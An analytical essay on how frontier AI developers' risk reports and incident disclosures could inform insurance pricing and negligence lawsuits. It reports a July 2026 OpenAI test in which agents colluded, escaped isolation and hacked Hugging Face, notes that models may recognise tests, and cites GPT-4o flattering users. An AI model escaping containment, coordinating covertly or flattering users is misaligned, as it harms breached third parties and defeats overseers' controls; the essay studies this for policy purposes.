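Disclosures contain almost no information about the size of losses. California's incident form covers the date, the reason the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use, but not its cost. The billion-dollar threshold sets only a minimum, so a disaster that meets it could cost $2 billion or $200 billion.

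The EU code comes closer, because companies that sign it must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. But they can give the estimate in words rather than numbers, and the published summary may leave it out.

#### How well protected

Disclosures cover safeguards best. An underwriter can read a developer's framework, compare it with a rival's and check whether the company changed it during the year. Both states require the developer to explain material changes within 30 days.

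A framework describes precautions without showing how well they work. The state acts require developers to cover certain topics but let them choose the level of safety. The acts also allow redactions for trade secrets, security or public safety, though developers must explain these where they can and keep the full text for five years. A model report must state how far outside evaluators were involved, but a developer could report that none were. Illinois's audits may help from 2027. A proposed successor to New York's RAISE Act would require audits by state-licensed firms, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

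#### How many at once

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $1 million to an AI failure. The expected total loss is $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, the total will rarely exceed $20 million, so the insurer can hold a modest reserve. If all 1,000 businesses use the same model and any failure hits them all at once, the expected total is still $10 million, but the insurer now faces a 1 per cent chance each year of losing $1 billion. Pooling does not average out correlated losses like these, because they affect many policyholders at the same time.

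The insurer therefore needs to know which model each client uses, including models built into other companies' software. Schwarcz and Wolff warn that AI models come from a few companies, much as most businesses depend on the same few software and cloud providers. None of the three regimes requires developers to publish which businesses use their models. Developers give only their names, addresses, owners and contacts on New York's registration form. The closest provision is Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act, which Kierans and colleagues summarise. When the Commission decides whether a model poses systemic risk, it presumes a large market impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Meeting that threshold shows that a model is popular, but an insurer would want to know whether its own clients are among those users and what they use the model for.

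### What an underwriter could take from a risk report

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is one of the most detailed documents of its kind. According to the summary in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), its 186 pages cover misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer didn't intend), AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. The part on misalignment is the most formal, so it should be the easiest to use for pricing.

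That part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims. For example, models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities, expected harm from known misalignment is "low", and severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model is "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

The report sets out specific ways a model could cause harm, which gives an underwriter a list of scenarios to cover or exclude. It describes the safeguards on internal use, such as automated monitoring, sealed-off test environments, human review of code changes and filters that block dangerous actions, and includes evaluations of some of the monitoring. The report also states that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would make good test results less reassuring. Underwriters could usefully ask about all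 of these in an insurance application.

The claims don't include a probability or a dollar figure, and readers could reasonably put very different numbers on the same words. Suppose one underwriter takes "very unlikely" to mean a 1 per cent chance that a dangerous model exists, and "somewhat likely" to mean a 70 per cent chance that the safeguards work. The chance that a dangerous model exists and the safeguards fail is then 0.3 per cent. A second underwriter reads the same words as 5 and 55 per cent and gets 2.25 per cent. If failure meant a $10 billion loss within the year, the first would charge $30 million and the second $225 million.

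Insurers want to know the "expected harm", but harm that is low for a catastrophe might still be expensive to insure. An expected loss of $50 million a year could be low for society but ruin a small insurer that charged $5 million to cover it.

Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The ban gives underwriters some reason to trust what developers publish. It may also encourage vagueness, because a risk estimate of "low" is much harder to prove false than one of "0.3 per cent".

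Timing is another problem. The report covers Anthropic's models up to 15 July 2026, before the release of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic used the most capable of these only internally. An insurer usually sells cover for the coming year, during which a frontier developer may release several models that no existing report describes. Changes between reports might help. Anthropic raised its rating for this risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, while noting that the evidence could still support the earlier rating. An insurer would probably want to charge more after that, but the ratings don't show how much more.

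### What an outside reviewer found

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has examined how well the August report supports its conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

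Those reasons matter for pricing. If the risk is low because of good safeguards, it may stay low when a better model arrives, and an insurer can reward the developer for maintaining them. If it is low because the model's ability is limited, the next model could raise it in the middle of a policy. A discount for the safeguards would reward the factor that METR thought contributed less to the low risk.

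Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An underwriter with only the public version could easily have overestimated the monitoring. In the earlier example, monitoring cut the premium from $100 million to $40 million. If the monitoring worked only half as well as it looked, the right premium would be $70 million, and an insurer relying on the public version would undercharge by $30 million a year.

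Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, but it made no redactions, and they say their conclusions didn't change during its checks. METR later got much more access for a review of the section on AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An insurer might want to raise the premium when a developer crosses such a threshold, but someone would first have to settle whether it had.

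METR had been harsher on the same subject earlier in the year, when its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its argument that the risk from automated research was very low. A reviewer who can see unpublished information is clearly useful to anyone setting a price. But Anthropic chose to give METR that access, and California's act doesn't require other developers to do the same.

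### A test that went wrong at OpenAI

OpenAI's published account of a test that went wrong in July 2026 is closer to raw incident data. The company was measuring the hacking skills of several agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as running software or browsing the web.

Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, according to Narayan, and OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards for the test. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This is close to the hypothetical escape in the first example, and it gives underwriters a real scenario to work from. But it isn't clear that California's act required a report, because a break-in that hurts nobody rarely qualifies and the act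 excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it.

An underwriter couldn't price the risk of catastrophe from even a long, honest list of such incidents. Suppose a developer's agents cause 20 of them a year. If one in 1,000 grows into a $10 billion disaster, the expected loss is $200 million a year. If one in 100,000 does, it is $2 million. To choose between these figures, the underwriter would have to know how likely a small incident is to become a disaster, which a list of small incidents doesn't show.

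The information may also not reach the people it concerns. Neither state act requires the developer or the state office to tell the victim of an incident. If a model broke into a company's systems and the company didn't notice, its insurer could renew the policy without knowing about the break-in.

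## How courts can use what developers disclose

A court can sometimes use a document that is too vague for an underwriter to price risk from, because the court decides who pays for harm that has already happened, while the underwriter has to put a figure on harm that may never happen. Someone who sues a frontier developer for negligence has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty by failing to take reasonable care, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates this kind of damage. Public documents are most useful for proving breach and hardly help to prove damage.

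Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a computer worm escaping from a developer's test. Suppose it does $500 million of damage to companies that never dealt with the developer. One of them, a small logistics firm, loses $3 million and wants to sue.

### Duty

Tort law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. This duty doesn't depend on a contract, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain, and it covers anyone an activity foreseeably puts at risk, so the logistics firm can sue without being a customer. If the developer's own risk report listed escape from a test as a danger, the developer would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the worm.

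The developer's liability is less clear if a criminal used the model to write the worm, because the developer has a defence if it can show that it couldn't have foreseen the crime. Van der Merwe and colleagues think AI companies' own warnings about misuse weaken this defence.

How much a disclosure helps a plaintiff depends largely on how specific the foresight has to be. A woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A published statement that a model may give advice on crimes shows that OpenAI foresaw this kind of harm, but not that it knew about this man. Such a statement should help more with a claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT carelessly than with a claim that it should have called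 the police.

Courts also decide partly on policy grounds whether a defendant owes a duty of care. Some have shielded gun makers from suits over foreseeable misuse because they thought such liability undesirable or too hard to administer. A California appeals court refused to revive negligence claims that four school districts had brought against social media companies over children's mental health (Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*). If a judge rejects a whole class of claims on policy grounds, evidence that the developer foresaw the harm won't change the outcome.

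### Breach and the cost of care

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from a 1947 opinion by the American judge Learned Hand. A defendant who did not take a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) was less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. If the precaution would only have reduced the risk, P is the amount by which it would have lowered the probability.

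Suppose isolating the test computers, like the better containment in the first example, would have cost $2 million a year and prevented an average of $2.5 million of damage a year. The developer would be negligent for not isolating them. But if its expert persuades the court that the yearly chance of escape was 0.6 per cent rather than 1 per cent, and that isolation would have halved it, the average damage prevented falls to $1.5 million a year. That is less than the cost of isolation, so the developer wins.

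Jurors seldom do this calculation explicitly, and nobody will know the probability to a tenth of a per cent. But a court needs less precision than an underwriter setting a premium, because it only has to decide whether the precaution was worth its cost. In the earlier example, two underwriters used the same risk report and estimated the expected loss at $30 million and $225 million. If a missing precaution cost $5 million and would have halved the risk, it would have cut the expected loss by $15 million on the lower estimate and $112.5 million on the higher one, so the developer was negligent either way.

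Jurors know that the disaster happened, which can make it seem more predictable than it was. A report from six months before it can help either side, because it records what the developer believed at the time.

Rivals' reports help show what reasonable care looks like. Courts generally treat failure to follow an industry's safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. If four rivals report isolating their test computers, the logistics firm can cite their practice as a comparison and as some evidence that the precaution is affordable. The comparison is weaker if the rivals report only that they use "appropriate" containment.

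Following common practice isn't a complete defence to a negligence claim. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat's owner for the lack of a working radio receiver, although tugs commonly went without one. A radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost. Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary guidance, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, already has some legal force through negligence law.

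The developer's own safety framework may be the most useful standard for judging its conduct, since California's act requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Courts often treat the breach of a statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, provided that the legislature meant the statute to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The developer could object that California's act is about disasters costing more than $1 billion, and the worm caused half that much damage. Following the framework wouldn't guarantee that the developer wins, because courts usually treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to show reasonable care.

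### Causation and damage

The logistics firm also has to trace the worm to this developer, which is hard if the victim may not know that a model was involved, as with AI-written malware.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how much disclosure can help. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. OpenAI worked out only afterwards that its agent was responsible, according to a letter that the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general sent to the company. OpenAI then published an account of the test, and Hugging Face published a technical timeline with more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. Anyone suing over that break-in could use public sources to connect the model to the damage. The agent also got into four other services, but the public accounts don't name them, so the disclosures don't help those services' customers.

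Besides identifying the model, the victim has to show that proper care would have prevented the harm. Past incidents can be good evidence of this. If a developer reported three earlier escapes through the same weak point, but none on the computers it had isolated, the logistics firm can argue that isolation would have stopped the worm.

Victims mostly prove damage from their own records, such as repair bills and records of lost stock. Nobody has a claim after a near miss, though it may reveal a great deal about risk. Tort law also protects people and property better than reputations or feelings, and it has no obvious way to value harm such as interference in an election. When losses are very large, judges sometimes limit what a company owes because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair.

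### What strict liability would make unnecessary

If courts held developers strictly liable for an abnormally dangerous activity, they would no longer consider the cost of isolating the computers, rivals' practices or the promises in the safety framework. Incident records would still matter for tracing the worm.

Judges would have a new use for risk reports when deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, because they consider how large the risk is and how far reasonable care can reduce it. A developer that reports serious danger remaining after all its safeguards gives courts an argument for strict liability.

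Strict product liability often resembles negligence. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT is defective on three grounds: it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, its dangers outweigh its benefits, and OpenAI could have chosen a safer design. The last two grounds require weighing risks against benefits, so a plaintiff needs much the same evidence as in a negligence case.

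These claims also require the court to accept that a chatbot is a product. Futurism explains that technology companies prefer to call what they sell a service because product liability doesn't apply to services. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found that courts usually didn't count software as a product unless it was part of a physical object. This may be changing. In Garcia v. Character.AI, the judge refused to dismiss a mother's suit against a chatbot company over her child's death. The Center for Humane Technology welcomed the ruling in *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, but the ruling didn't establish that the chatbot was defective.

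### What disclosure adds to discovery

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its staff under oath. This process, called discovery, can reach emails, test logs and private reviews that reveal far more than what a developer publishes. It may also reach the confidential incident reports that developers file with California and New York, because an exemption from public-records law probably wouldn't by itself stop a victim from demanding the developer's own copy.

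Discovery usually begins only after the victim has sued. In federal court, a judge can dismiss a complaint that doesn't contain enough facts to make the claim plausible, and can do so before the victim has seen any internal documents. Public reports can supply the facts the complaint needs.

Disclosures can show lawyers what evidence to request. In an August 2026 letter, the Iowa Attorney General's coalition told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material or risk court sanctions. Several categories quote OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face incident. One covers all cases in which OpenAI's models found exposed login details and used them on other services. An outsider wouldn't have known to request this if OpenAI hadn't mentioned such cases.

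State governments can demand documents before suing, a power private victims generally lack, so states depend less on public information. In June, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states, seeking records on advertising, user engagement and the treatment of minors (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*).

Disclosure also reaches people who aren't part of a lawsuit. Most viable tort claims settle before judgment, and the parties often agree to keep the evidence confidential. R Street's *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* criticises litigation for hiding useful information this way, and prefers transparency and industry standards to broad new liability. The criticism is fair, but it is also a reason to have public reports alongside lawsuits, because the logistics firm can still read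 a public report if the worm's first victim settles in secret.

Finally, disclosure helps people decide whether to sue. Suppose the logistics firm's lawyer would have to spend $600,000 on the case and would earn $1 million, a third of the award, by winning. The case is then worth taking only if the chance of winning is above 60 per cent. If the firm knows only that a worm hit it, the chance might be 40 per cent, and the lawyer declines. A report that traces the worm to the developer's test might raise the chance to 70 per cent, and the lawyer accepts. The report could instead show that the developer had isolated its computers properly and that the worm escaped through a flaw nobody knew about, which would save everyone the cost of a weak case.

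### What plaintiffs against OpenAI rely on

OpenAI faced about 80 tort and state suits in the United States by mid-October 2026, according to the unofficial count in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026). Many of the best-known suits concern suicides and killings by ChatGPT users. The suits show what evidence lawyers use, though none concerns a catastrophe in the legal sense.

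Florida sued in June and eight more states followed on 14 October. The eight accuse OpenAI of breaking consumer protection laws (Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026)), mainly by calling its products safe when they weren't. Florida makes similar accusations but adds claims for negligence, gross negligence, defective design and failure to warn. This is the evidence it offers on four points that matter to those claims:

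| What Florida wants to show | OpenAI's own publications | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI knew of the danger | The 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes | Interviews and blog posts by its chief executive, Sam Altman |
| It tested too little | Its Preparedness Framework, which Florida uses as a yardstick | Former staff and press reports that a one-week evaluation replaced months of testing |
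| GPT-4o flattered users | A 2025 post admitting that its answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" | Chat logs, studies and a former OpenAI researcher's analysis |
| ChatGPT contributed to particular deaths | None | Chat logs, victims' lawsuits and news reports |

OpenAI's publications are useful here, but they are a small part of the case. Only two of the complaint's 128 footnotes cite a document in which OpenAI describes a model's failings. Most of the rest cite journalism, academic studies, other lawsuits and insiders' accounts, including testimony in Elon Musk's case against the company.

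Florida also alleges that OpenAI never warned users that ChatGPT might suggest violence or self-harm. OpenAI could cite the GPT-4 report as a warning, but few users read technical reports. A developer can therefore publish enough to prove it knew about a danger without adequately warning users.

The October suits draw more directly on a developer's incident disclosure. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they cite OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face to argue that the company's agents are dangerous, and that Iowa brings a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. Six of the eight states suing had signed the August letter. OpenAI's account of a failed test became evidence against it in less than three months, though under consumer protection laws that don't require the same proof as negligence.

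Private plaintiffs rely more on chat logs. Raine and Raine's *First Amended Complaint* accuses OpenAI of negligence and defective design, among other claims, after the couple's 16-year-old son, Adam, had long conversations with ChatGPT and died by suicide. The family's side also accuses OpenAI of twice changing its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in ways that kept ChatGPT talking about self-harm (Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*). OpenAI blames misuse of ChatGPT. If a company publishes each version of its rules, outsiders can see what it changed and when, but only the chat logs show what ChatGPT told Adam.

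A California judge has grouped the Raines' case with others in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In November, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible.

Lyons v. OpenAI concerns a man who killed his mother after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss or pause the case because of a similar one in state court. In April 2026, the judge refused (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)) and accused the company of having "repeatedly misstat[ed] the law", according to Courthouse News. The ruling concerned which court should hear the case and did not address whether OpenAI had been careless.

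In the other ruling, a judge ordered OpenAI to give a woman's lawyers her former boyfriend's ChatGPT logs within days (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). She feared he would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her and had sued under a pseudonym, with negligence and product claims (Edelson PC's *Complaint*, 2026). She wasn't a party to those chats, and no developer would include them in a public report.

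Chat logs would be less useful in a case about an agent that escaped from a test, because there may have been no user or conversation. Lawyers would then need the developer's incident records, so disclosure is likely to matter more in a catastrophe case than it has in these suits.

### Whether candour costs the developer

Anthropic warns investors in the prospectus for its 2026 share sale that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). The worry is reasonable, because the Florida Attorney General uses OpenAI's and Altman's warnings about human extinction to argue that the dangers of ChatGPT outweigh its benefits. Florida would have had less to quote from a company that had never discussed the subject.

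Fixing a model can also create evidence. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, four days after releasing it, and explained that training on users' approval had made the model less accurate. State attorneys general now treat that sequence of events as a possible unfair practice, according to *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* by theinnovationattorney.

Suppose a developer discovers that its test computers are poorly isolated, with a 1 per cent chance a year of a $500 million loss. If it neither publishes the finding nor fixes the problem, victims have an even chance of winning in court, so it expects to pay $2.5 million a year. If it publishes but doesn't act, their chance rises to 70 per cent and the expected bill to $3.5 million. If it publishes and spends $2 million on isolation, it has taken reasonable care and owes victims nothing. Publishing therefore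 adds $1 million a year to the expected bill only if the developer leaves the problem alone, and once it has published, fixing the problem is the cheaper choice.

In real cases, a frontier developer reports many remaining risks and can't remove them all. Jurors who know that a disaster followed may decide that the developer's fix was inadequate and quote its own report as proof, so a cautious lawyer would still tell it to write less.

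It is hard to tell whether developers follow that advice. Anthropic's August risk report uses phrases such as "very unlikely" instead of numbers, and the public version left out examples that METR saw in the internal one. Fear of lawsuits could explain both, but so could honest uncertainty or a wish not to help attackers. By contrast, Anthropic's prospectus devotes 69,800 words to risk, about 30 per cent of the filing, but investors can sue over risks that a prospectus omits, so the company had a legal reason to disclose them. OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face break-in despite the obvious possibility of lawsuits, but the victim had already gone to the FBI. Neither example shows what a developer does when it alone knows about a problem. Comparing the same companies' reports before and after the October suits would be a better test.

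Vague public wording gives a developer limited protection, because plaintiffs can obtain the precise internal version through discovery. A developer that wants more protection has to avoid creating the internal record. Lawyers for hacked companies have done this by restricting what investigators write down. Keeping no record is worse than publishing a vague report, because the company's own engineers lose the information too.

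Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation lowers a careful developer's liability. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers treated good risk-management records as a sign of due care. The argument is plausible for a developer that found a danger and dealt with it, but less reassuring for one that released a model despite a known danger, which is the case where the public most needs the record.

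### What partial protection would cost victims

Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a victim can't use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove negligence or a defect, so companies needn't fear that a repair will be treated as an admission of fault. The rule would cover a decision to isolate the test computers after the worm escaped, but many courts don't extend it to the company's written analysis of what went wrong.

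Victims of plane crashes can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in a damages suit, though they can use the factual records its investigators compile. A legislature could likewise keep AI incident reports out of court while leaving the underlying facts open to discovery.

The cost to victims depends on how much evidence the protection covers. With the report as evidence, the logistics firm has a 70 per cent chance of winning $3 million, an expected award of $2.1 million before legal fees. If a law excludes the report and everything the firm finds because of it, the chance falls back to 40 per cent, the lawyer declines the case, and the firm gets nothing. If the law excludes only the report, and the firm can use it to find the same facts in discovery, the chance might be 65 per cent. The lawyer still takes the case, and the expected award is $1.95 million.

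Protecting only reports of near misses from use in lawsuits would affect fewer claims, since nobody has been hurt yet, but anyone the same fault later injures would lose the best evidence that the developer knew about it. A compromise would be to protect each report for a fixed period, say 90 days, and withdraw the protection if the developer hasn't fixed the fault by then.

These protections are easiest to justify for voluntary reports, which a developer could stop writing. California and New York already require reports of serious incidents, so protecting those reports would mainly make them more detailed, and victims would lose evidence that the developer had to record anyway.

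## How insurers turn information into a premium

A court looks back at one disaster, but an insurer has to set a price before anything has gone wrong. It builds the premium from four parts:

*premium = expected claims + expenses + charge for uncertainty + charge for capital*

Expected claims are the number of claims a client is likely to make in a year, multiplied by their average size. Expenses include commissions, underwriters' salaries and the cost of handling claims. The charge for uncertainty protects the insurer if its estimate of claims is too low. Capital is the money an insurer holds so that it can still pay claims in a bad year, and the investors who supply it expect a return.

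### Pricing a chatbot's mistakes

Suppose a travel company has an AI agent that rebooks flights and issues refunds. The company wants a policy that pays up to $1 million a year if the agent's mistakes cost customers money. Similar clients each make an average of one claim every five years, and the average claim is $100,000, so the insurer expects to pay $20,000 a year in claims, plus $8,000 in expenses.

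The insurer needs a charge for uncertainty because selling more policies doesn't correct a bad estimate. With 500 such clients it expects 100 claims a year, and luck will usually move that number by about ten either way. If the true rate is one claim every three years, it will face about 167, and with twice as many clients the shortfall would be twice as large. It adds $6,000 to the premium for this uncertainty. Investors also want 10 per cent a year on the $60,000 of capital it holds for the policy, which adds another $6,000. The premium comes to $40,000, twice the expected claims.

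An incident record can change this price a good deal. Suppose about one serious agent error in twenty leads to a claim, because staff catch the others in time. The travel company shows the insurer its log for the past three years. If the log lists six serious errors, or two a year, the insurer should expect one claim in ten years. If it lists 24, or eight a year, the insurer should expect four claims in ten years.

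| Part of the premium | No record | Two errors a year | Eight errors a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $20,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Expenses | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Charge for uncertainty | $6,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Charge for capital | $6,000 | $4,000 | $9,000 |
| Premium | $40,000 | $24,000 | $65,000 |

The figures in the table are based on the assumption that the log lets the insurer cut its charge for uncertainty from 30 to 20 per cent of expected claims. A premium can also reward care, since a company that cut its errors from eight a year to two would save $41,000 a year.

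A record of past claims alone would have been much less useful, because many high-risk companies have a clean claims history. The company with two errors a year has a 74 per cent chance of going three years without a claim, but the company with eight still has a 30 per cent chance.

Any record also goes out of date, and with AI agents this can happen within months. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes OpenClaw, an agent that can read a user's email and run commands on their computer. It changed its name twice within a week of its release, and by March 2026 more than 260,000 people had bookmarked it on the software site GitHub. A three-year record of errors by a chatbot that only answered questions would be a poor guide to the risks of such an agent.

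The average size of a loss can be harder to estimate than how often losses occur. CSIS lists AI losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for wrong information from Air Canada's chatbot, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's copyright settlement. It concludes that the premium is "a guess". The list overstates the problem because it mixes very different events. The Anthropic settlement was about pirated books, while another loss on the list, of $25 million, came from a fraud against the engineering firm Arup that used a deepfake of its executives.

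Insurers can also limit how much they pay on each claim. If 99 claims cost $1,000 each and one costs $25 million, the average is about $251,000, and nearly all of it comes from a single event. With a limit of $1 million, the average falls to about $11,000. The limit makes the policy much easier to price, but the client or its victims bear the other $24 million.

### How safer clients leave the pool

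An insurer without good records has to charge careful and careless clients the same premium. For example, a market might contain five equally large groups of companies, with expected annual claims per company of $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000. Each company knows which group it belongs to, but the insurer doesn't. Expenses and other charges come to $8,000 a policy, and every company would pay up to $10,000 more than its expected claims to insure the risk.

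If the insurer could tell the groups apart, it would charge each company $8,000 more than its expected claims, and all of them would buy. Since it can't, it charges them all $38,000, which is their average expected claims of $30,000 plus $8,000. The two safest groups find this too expensive. The insurer then loses money on the clients who remain, so it raises the price the next year.

| Year | Premium | Expected claims of the groups that buy | Insurer's average cost per policy |
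|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $38,000 | $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000 | $48,000 |
| 2 | $48,000 | $40,000 and $50,000 | $53,000 |
| 3 | $53,000 | $50,000 | $58,000 |
| 4 | $58,000 | $50,000 | $58,000 |

Four fifths of the companies end up without cover. If the insurer also adds $3,000 because it is unsure who its clients are, the premium reaches $61,000 and the remaining fifth leaves too.

This collapse happens only if companies know their own risk better than the insurer does. If they know as little as the insurer, the safe ones have no reason to leave. With a technology as new as AI agents, many companies probably don't know whether they are among the safe ones.

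There is some evidence of adverse selection in AI insurance. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a report for the insurance industry's Geneva Association, surveyed 600 people who help to buy insurance for companies. Firms that used generative AI heavily, or had already suffered severe failures, were more interested in cover than others. This isn't conclusive, because an insurer that asks about both can charge accordingly. But in a mid-2025 survey of the Lloyd's of London market, cited by CSIS, respondents admitted that underwriters collected little data on how clients use AI.

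### Why the information might need to be public

An insurer can question applicants without a disclosure law, and it can often refuse a claim if the client lied about something important. According to CSIS, underwriters at the insurer Beazley now ask standard questions about how applicants govern their AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), for which Trout works, requires clients to hold a certificate that outside testers check every quarter. The case for public information therefore depends on what an insurer can't find out from its own clients.

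One such gap is the frequency of rare events. If a certain failure hits one client in 5,000 each year, an insurer with 500 clients will see it about once a decade. Twenty insurers of that size would see two cases a year between them. Some of the data already exists, since one in five insurance professionals told the broker Gallagher that their clients had suffered AI-related losses, according to Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*

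CSIS wants the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to run an anonymous database of AI incidents, modelled on the aviation system that receives tens of thousands of reports a year from pilots and air traffic controllers. Esmer and Ozel (2026) also call for a standardised system to track AI's harms, with independent verification, in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*. An anonymous database would help an insurer estimate the average risk for a class of clients, but not distinguish careful applicants from careless ones. Insurers could also pool their claims data privately, so its usefulness to them supports sharing data more than publishing it.

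To compare companies, an insurer needs figures that identify the company they describe. Eight serious errors a year is a bad record if similar companies have two, but a good one if they have thirty. An insurer knows its own clients' figures but not those of companies that insure elsewhere, and a new insurer has no client figures to compare an applicant's with.

Public information matters most when the applicant doesn't know the answer. The travel company can describe its own agent, but it can't say how the frontier developer tested the underlying model, and its insurer has no contract with the developer entitling it to ask. In 2024, the insurer AXA XL introduced an AI endorsement (an addition to a policy) that covers companies that develop or run their own generative models, but not companies that use a service such as ChatGPT. CSIS explains that underwriters can check a client's safeguards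 much more easily if the client controls the model.

A reinsurer, which insures other insurers, might cover forty of them without seeing any of their clients' application forms. To estimate how much it could lose if one AI model failed, it would need to know how many of those clients use the model. It would be very hard to calculate that number from forty sets of confidential answers to different questions.

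Finally, public reports help insurers check companies' answers. If a company tells its insurer about two incidents and a regulator about eight, an insurer that can read both reports can see the discrepancy. Insurers can't yet check frontier developers this way under the California and New York acts, because the developers' incident reports are confidential.

The counter-argument is that private audits reveal more than public disclosure. METR, for instance, learned things from Anthropic's internal risk report that the public version left out. A developer can be franker with an underwriter than with the public, because plaintiffs are less likely to find out what it said and use it in court. The insurer also has a reason to pay for a good audit, since it can use the findings to win the safest clients. It would lose that advantage if it had to publish them.

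The choice between the two probably depends on cost. A $15,000 audit would use up most of a $24,000 premium, so the travel company's insurer will rely on whatever it can look up. An insurer offering a frontier developer $300 million of cover can easily afford a $1 million inspection. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) points out that even assessing a cyber risk can require intrusive access to a firm's systems, and a large client is more likely to think the cover worth the intrusion.

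It also matters who pays the auditor. Weil objects that developers who choose and pay their own auditors will shop around for lenient ones, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that the state would license the auditors, and that an insurer relying on an audit would have its own money at stake. The second argument is stronger, but it applies only if the developer buys insurance. Fathom, which developed the licensed-auditor model, paid for the CSIS study that recommends it.

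### Letting applicants reveal their own risk

Insurers can also address hidden risk through what economists call screening. They offer a choice of policies designed so that careful and careless clients will pick different ones. The policies usually differ in their deductible, the part of a loss that the client pays.

In a simple example, two companies each face at most one $100,000 loss a year, with a 10 per cent chance for the careful company and a 40 per cent chance for the careless one. An uninsured loss also disrupts the business, so each company counts every dollar of uninsured loss as $1.50. The insurer offers full cover for $40,000 or a policy with a $70,000 deductible for $3,000, with its expenses left out of both premiums. The table shows each company's premium plus the expected cost of its uninsured losses.

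| Choice | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Full cover | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| $70,000 deductible | $13,500 | $45,000 |
| No insurance | $15,000 | $60,000 |

The careful company chooses the policy with a deductible, the careless one buys full cover, and the insurer breaks even on both without asking either about its safeguards. This works only if the deductible is large enough. With a deductible of $50,000, the insurer could offer the careful company a premium of $5,000, but the careless company would want that policy too, because its total cost would be only $35,000. The insurer would then collect $5,000 from a client whose claims average $20,000 a year.

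Under this arrangement, the careful company goes without most of the cover it wants. If it could prove that its risk was 10 per cent, it could buy full cover for $10,000 and be $3,500 better off. An audit or a public report is therefore worth having only if it costs the company less than $3,500 a year.

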